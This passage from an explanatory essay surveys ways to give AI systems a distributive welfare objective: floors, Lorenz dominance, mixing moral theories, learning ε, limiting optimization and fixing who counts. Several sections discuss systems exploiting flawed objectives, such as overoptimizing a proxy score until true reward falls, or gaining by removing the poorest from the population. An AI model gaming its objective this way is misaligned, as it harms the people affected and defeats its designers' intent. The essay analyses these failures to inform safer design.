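Here wₙ is person n's weight and bₙ is their floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution also maximizes a sum with weights wₙ + ηₙ, where ηₙ can be positive only for people who end up exactly at their floor. The designer sets the floors, and the calculation finds each person's extra weight, ηₙ.

One advantage of a floor of 0 is that the system can always meet it by choosing at random. Another is that it doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, because multiplying someone's numbers by ten never changes whether their welfare is above 0. Maximin over learned rewards did require that comparison, and the weighted sum above the floor still needs a common scale.

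Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Both standard RLHF and maximizing total welfare left some people worse off than they would be with a model that chooses at random. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped further as the floor rose. The study calculated these results from fitted preferences and did not retrain a chatbot. Most of the drop in average welfare came from a few people whose floors were hard to meet. A developer could therefore improve the results for everyone else by leaving those few out of the survey, much as Texas schools left low scorers out of the test.

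### Acting only where measures agree

A system could also act only when a wide range of welfare functions agree. To apply this test, called *Lorenz dominance*, list the amounts from lowest to highest and keep a running total. One distribution dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. Every prioritarian sum, Atkinson equivalent and generalized Gini function then ranks it at least as high. For the five actions that opened the comparison of formulas, the totals are:

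| Action | Running totals |
|---|---|
| None | 10, 30, 60, 160 |
| Add 2 to the poorest | 12, 32, 62, 162 |
| Add 3 to the second poorest | 10, 33, 63, 163 |
| Add 12 to the richest | 10, 30, 60, 172 |
| Destroy 20 of the richest person's income | 10, 30, 60, 140 |

Each of the three gifts dominates doing nothing, and doing nothing dominates destroying income. No gift dominates another, because their totals cross. For example, the gift to the poorest produces a higher total than the gift to the second poorest at the first step, but a lower total at the second step. The system therefore has to ask a person to choose among the gifts.

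Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, used Lorenz dominance to plan transport lines in simulations of Xi'an and Amsterdam. They divided each city into two to ten groups by house prices. In Xi'an, their basic method left officials fewer than ten plans to choose from, however many groups there were. A rival method, which rejected a plan only if another was better for some group and worse for none, left more than sixty plans when there were ten groups. Michailidis and colleagues also point out, as a weakness, that neither (8, 0) nor (3, 4) dominates the other, so an option that gives one group nothing can stay on the list because its total is higher.

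Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, look for a short list of policies that covers every power mean from maximin to the plain average, or equivalently every ε from infinity to 0. In data from an Indian maternal health program, a single policy achieved at least 92% of the best possible score at every ε. In a taxi simulation, a single policy achieved only 66%, but ten together reached 99%. A designer could check this first to learn whether the choice of ε is worth debating. However, Kim and colleagues chose from policies they had already trained, and a stronger search may find policies on which the formulas differ far more.

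Deferring to people works for a transport plan but not for thousands of decisions an hour. A system that can't wait for people to decide needs a default, which is itself a distributive rule. Requiring measures to agree doesn't protect people from being removed from the population. If distributions are compared per head, removing the poorest of four people leaves a distribution that dominates the original.

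### Mixing measures under moral uncertainty

A designer who can't decide between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 could give each a probability and maximize the expected value. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* allows for this kind of mixture, in which the candidates are prioritarian and differ only in the degree of priority. But the two sums have no common unit. Suppose the sum of √x and the sum of −1/x each have a probability of 50%. With the four people's incomes as given, adding 12 to the richest raises the mixture by 0.29, while adding 2 to the poorest raises it by 0.16. If the same incomes are measured in hundreds, the gains are 0.08 and 0.85, which reverses the ranking. Averaging the equally distributed equivalents avoids this problem, because both are amounts of income.

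Voting between theories is another option. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) tests several voting rules in simple versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a trolley away from some people and toward another person. Under Nash voting, each theory gets a number of votes that depends on its credence (how probable the designer thinks it is). If there is only one decision, each theory casts all its votes, so the theory with the highest credence wins however many people are on the track. If a designer gave 60% credence to maximizing the average and 40% to maximin, the 40% would therefore have no effect, even if someone faced ruin. Another rule, variance voting, does respond to the stakes.

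The credence given to each moral theory may also have to change with the context. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how context affects these credences and therefore the result of combining the theories. The Finnish respondents who favored equal wages but opposed transfers are a reason to expect such effects.

Mixing works worst when the population can change. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as more lives are at stake, maximizing expected moral value increasingly favors what the total and critical-level views recommend, even if the designer gives those views little credence. Suppose everyone is at 100, and the system can add people at 10. Average welfare can't fall by more than 90, however many people the system adds, but each new person raises the total by 10. If a point of average welfare counts as much as a point of total welfare, adding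 900 people raises expected moral value even with 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view. Some philosophers would instead model a bargain between the theories, partly to prevent a view with little credence from dominating in this way.

### Learning the welfare function

Another approach is to infer ε from people's judgments. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a policy maker's judgments follow some power mean, and proves that an algorithm can learn which one from a manageable number of examples, even noisy ones. The policy maker can rate distributions or say which of two is better. For instance, preferring (12, 18, 30, 100) to (10, 27, 27, 96) implies an ε above about 1.74.

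Restricting the search to power means prevents leveling down, because no power mean rises when someone loses and nobody gains. A more flexible model trained on the same answers might not prevent it. But the restricted method can't represent the views of the many people who reject the Pigou–Dalton principle. And, like a survey estimate, an ε learned from ordinary cases still determines what happens in extreme ones.

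### Limiting the optimization

If the worst results come from strong optimization, a designer could keep the crude formula and limit how strongly the system optimizes it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, because training never produces a model that satisfies its stated objective exactly. Marklund and colleagues prove that a tight enough limit can help, but they don't say how a designer would find it in practice.

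A limit helps only if the formula's errors lie far from what the system already does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a calculation with a handful of possible outputs. The first flawed score overrates two bad outputs that are rare at the start. As optimization gets stronger, the true reward rises to 0.666 and then falls to 0.398. A weaker method that can shift the starting probabilities only so far ends at 0.603. The second flawed score overrates an output that is already common. The weaker method then ends with a true reward of 0.042, although the flawed score is 0.870.

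An Atkinson objective at ε = 0.5 goes badly wrong only near zero incomes and vast fortunes, so a limit could keep the system away from those cases. An inequality index, however, is wrong even about ordinary actions, such as turning down a rich applicant. A system that minimizes the Gini coefficient but may cut any income by at most 10% a year would still reduce the richest person's income from 100 to 90 in the first year and to 39 by the ninth.

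### Fixing who counts

None of these designs prevents a system from gaining by changing the population. The obvious remedy is to list the people before the system acts and keep everyone on the list, whatever happens to them. Chen and Hooker take a first step by naming the stakeholders before choosing a welfare function, but their example involves loan applicants, and the bank's decision doesn't change how many there are.

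With a fixed list, the death of the person with 10 would leave a 0 in the data, so the minimum would fall to 0 instead of rising to 20, and the Gini coefficient would rise from 0.44 to 0.52 instead of falling to 0.36. At ε = 1 or higher, however, that permanent 0 would leave the system with no reason to help the survivors, a problem that recording lifetime amounts avoids.

Births are harder to handle because a fixed list gives no weight to children born after its date, so a system planning for decades could use up whatever those children will need. Including them requires a critical level or something similar. An outside body could update the list every year, but a system that plans beyond the next update could still influence who will be on it. This design is supported only by argument so far, and its details matter a great deal.

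### The case for assigning no distributive measure

Some people would give the system no inequality measure because they think justice concerns rights, institutions and relations between people more than the pattern of who has what. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that free choices upset any such pattern. Suppose four people have incomes of 40 each, and three of them pay the fourth 5 each for a concert. They now have 35, 35, 35 and 55. All four candidate measures rank this below the equal division, although everyone agreed to the exchange. Measuring welfare instead of income weakens the objection because the concert then counts as a benefit, but a system rarely has good enough data to do this.

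A distributive pattern also leaves out what an action expresses. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, responded to a lawsuit against marriage licenses for same-sex couples by suspending all marriage licenses until the courts ruled. The legal scholar Deborah Brake sees this as leveling down in support of equality, and gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. A county that stopped all marriages out of hostility to same-sex couples would have produced the same distribution. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* therefore has auditors check for structural injustice separately from the distribution.

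Another argument is that developers have no authority to choose the measure. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, assumes that AI systems maximize a single measurable objective while people want different things, so nearly every system creates winners and losers. Kasy concludes that the public should control the objectives, as well as the data and computing infrastructure needed to pursue them. This is an argument against a company choosing ε privately, but not against using a measure, because Kasy also wants evaluators to add up gains and losses explicitly.

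A general assistant that drafts letters or fixes code does not divide anything among a population. If it had a distributive goal, it might do worse work for a rich landlord negotiating with a poorer tenant, and the landlord would have good reason not to trust it.

### The rule that is already there

The usual reply is that any system that allocates something already follows a distributive rule, and leaving the rule unstated only hides it. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) holds that every prediction policy advances some social preferences, and suggests working backwards from a policy to the welfare function it maximizes. Even an ordinary chatbot's training contains such a rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, standard RLHF has the same average effect as answering each question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's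 choice. Whoever recruits the raters therefore decides how much weight each kind of person gets.

Experiments suggest that these hidden rules differ from most people's. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how people and several models choose between allocations. In one problem, where only one option gave everyone the same payoff, 32.6% of people chose that option, GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

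Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models assign jobs to 12 smaller models and scored the results by (1 − Gini) × return on cost. They conclude that most of the models favor efficiency even when it leads to severe inequality. All 20 distributed jobs less equally than random assignment, but none scored above 70 for efficiency, while a simple rule that favored the recipients with the best returns scored 122. Some of the inequality may therefore come from errors in identifying which recipients were good at the work. Shorter limits on the models' output also made the distribution less equal, while threats or temptations in the prompt made it more equal.

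*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) gives the strongest argument against these alternatives. It cites a theorem that, under certain axioms, the best state of society must maximize some function of people's utilities, and any other consideration can only break ties. People who think justice depends on rights or history can reject those axioms because the axioms make the ranking of states depend almost entirely on utilities.

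The reply gives developers a reason to find out what rule their systems follow and to publish it, but they can do both without training a system to maximize that rule. For example, estimating the ε implied by a bank's past loans doesn't change anyone's loan, but training a system to maximize a formula with that ε leads it to search for gaps in the formula.
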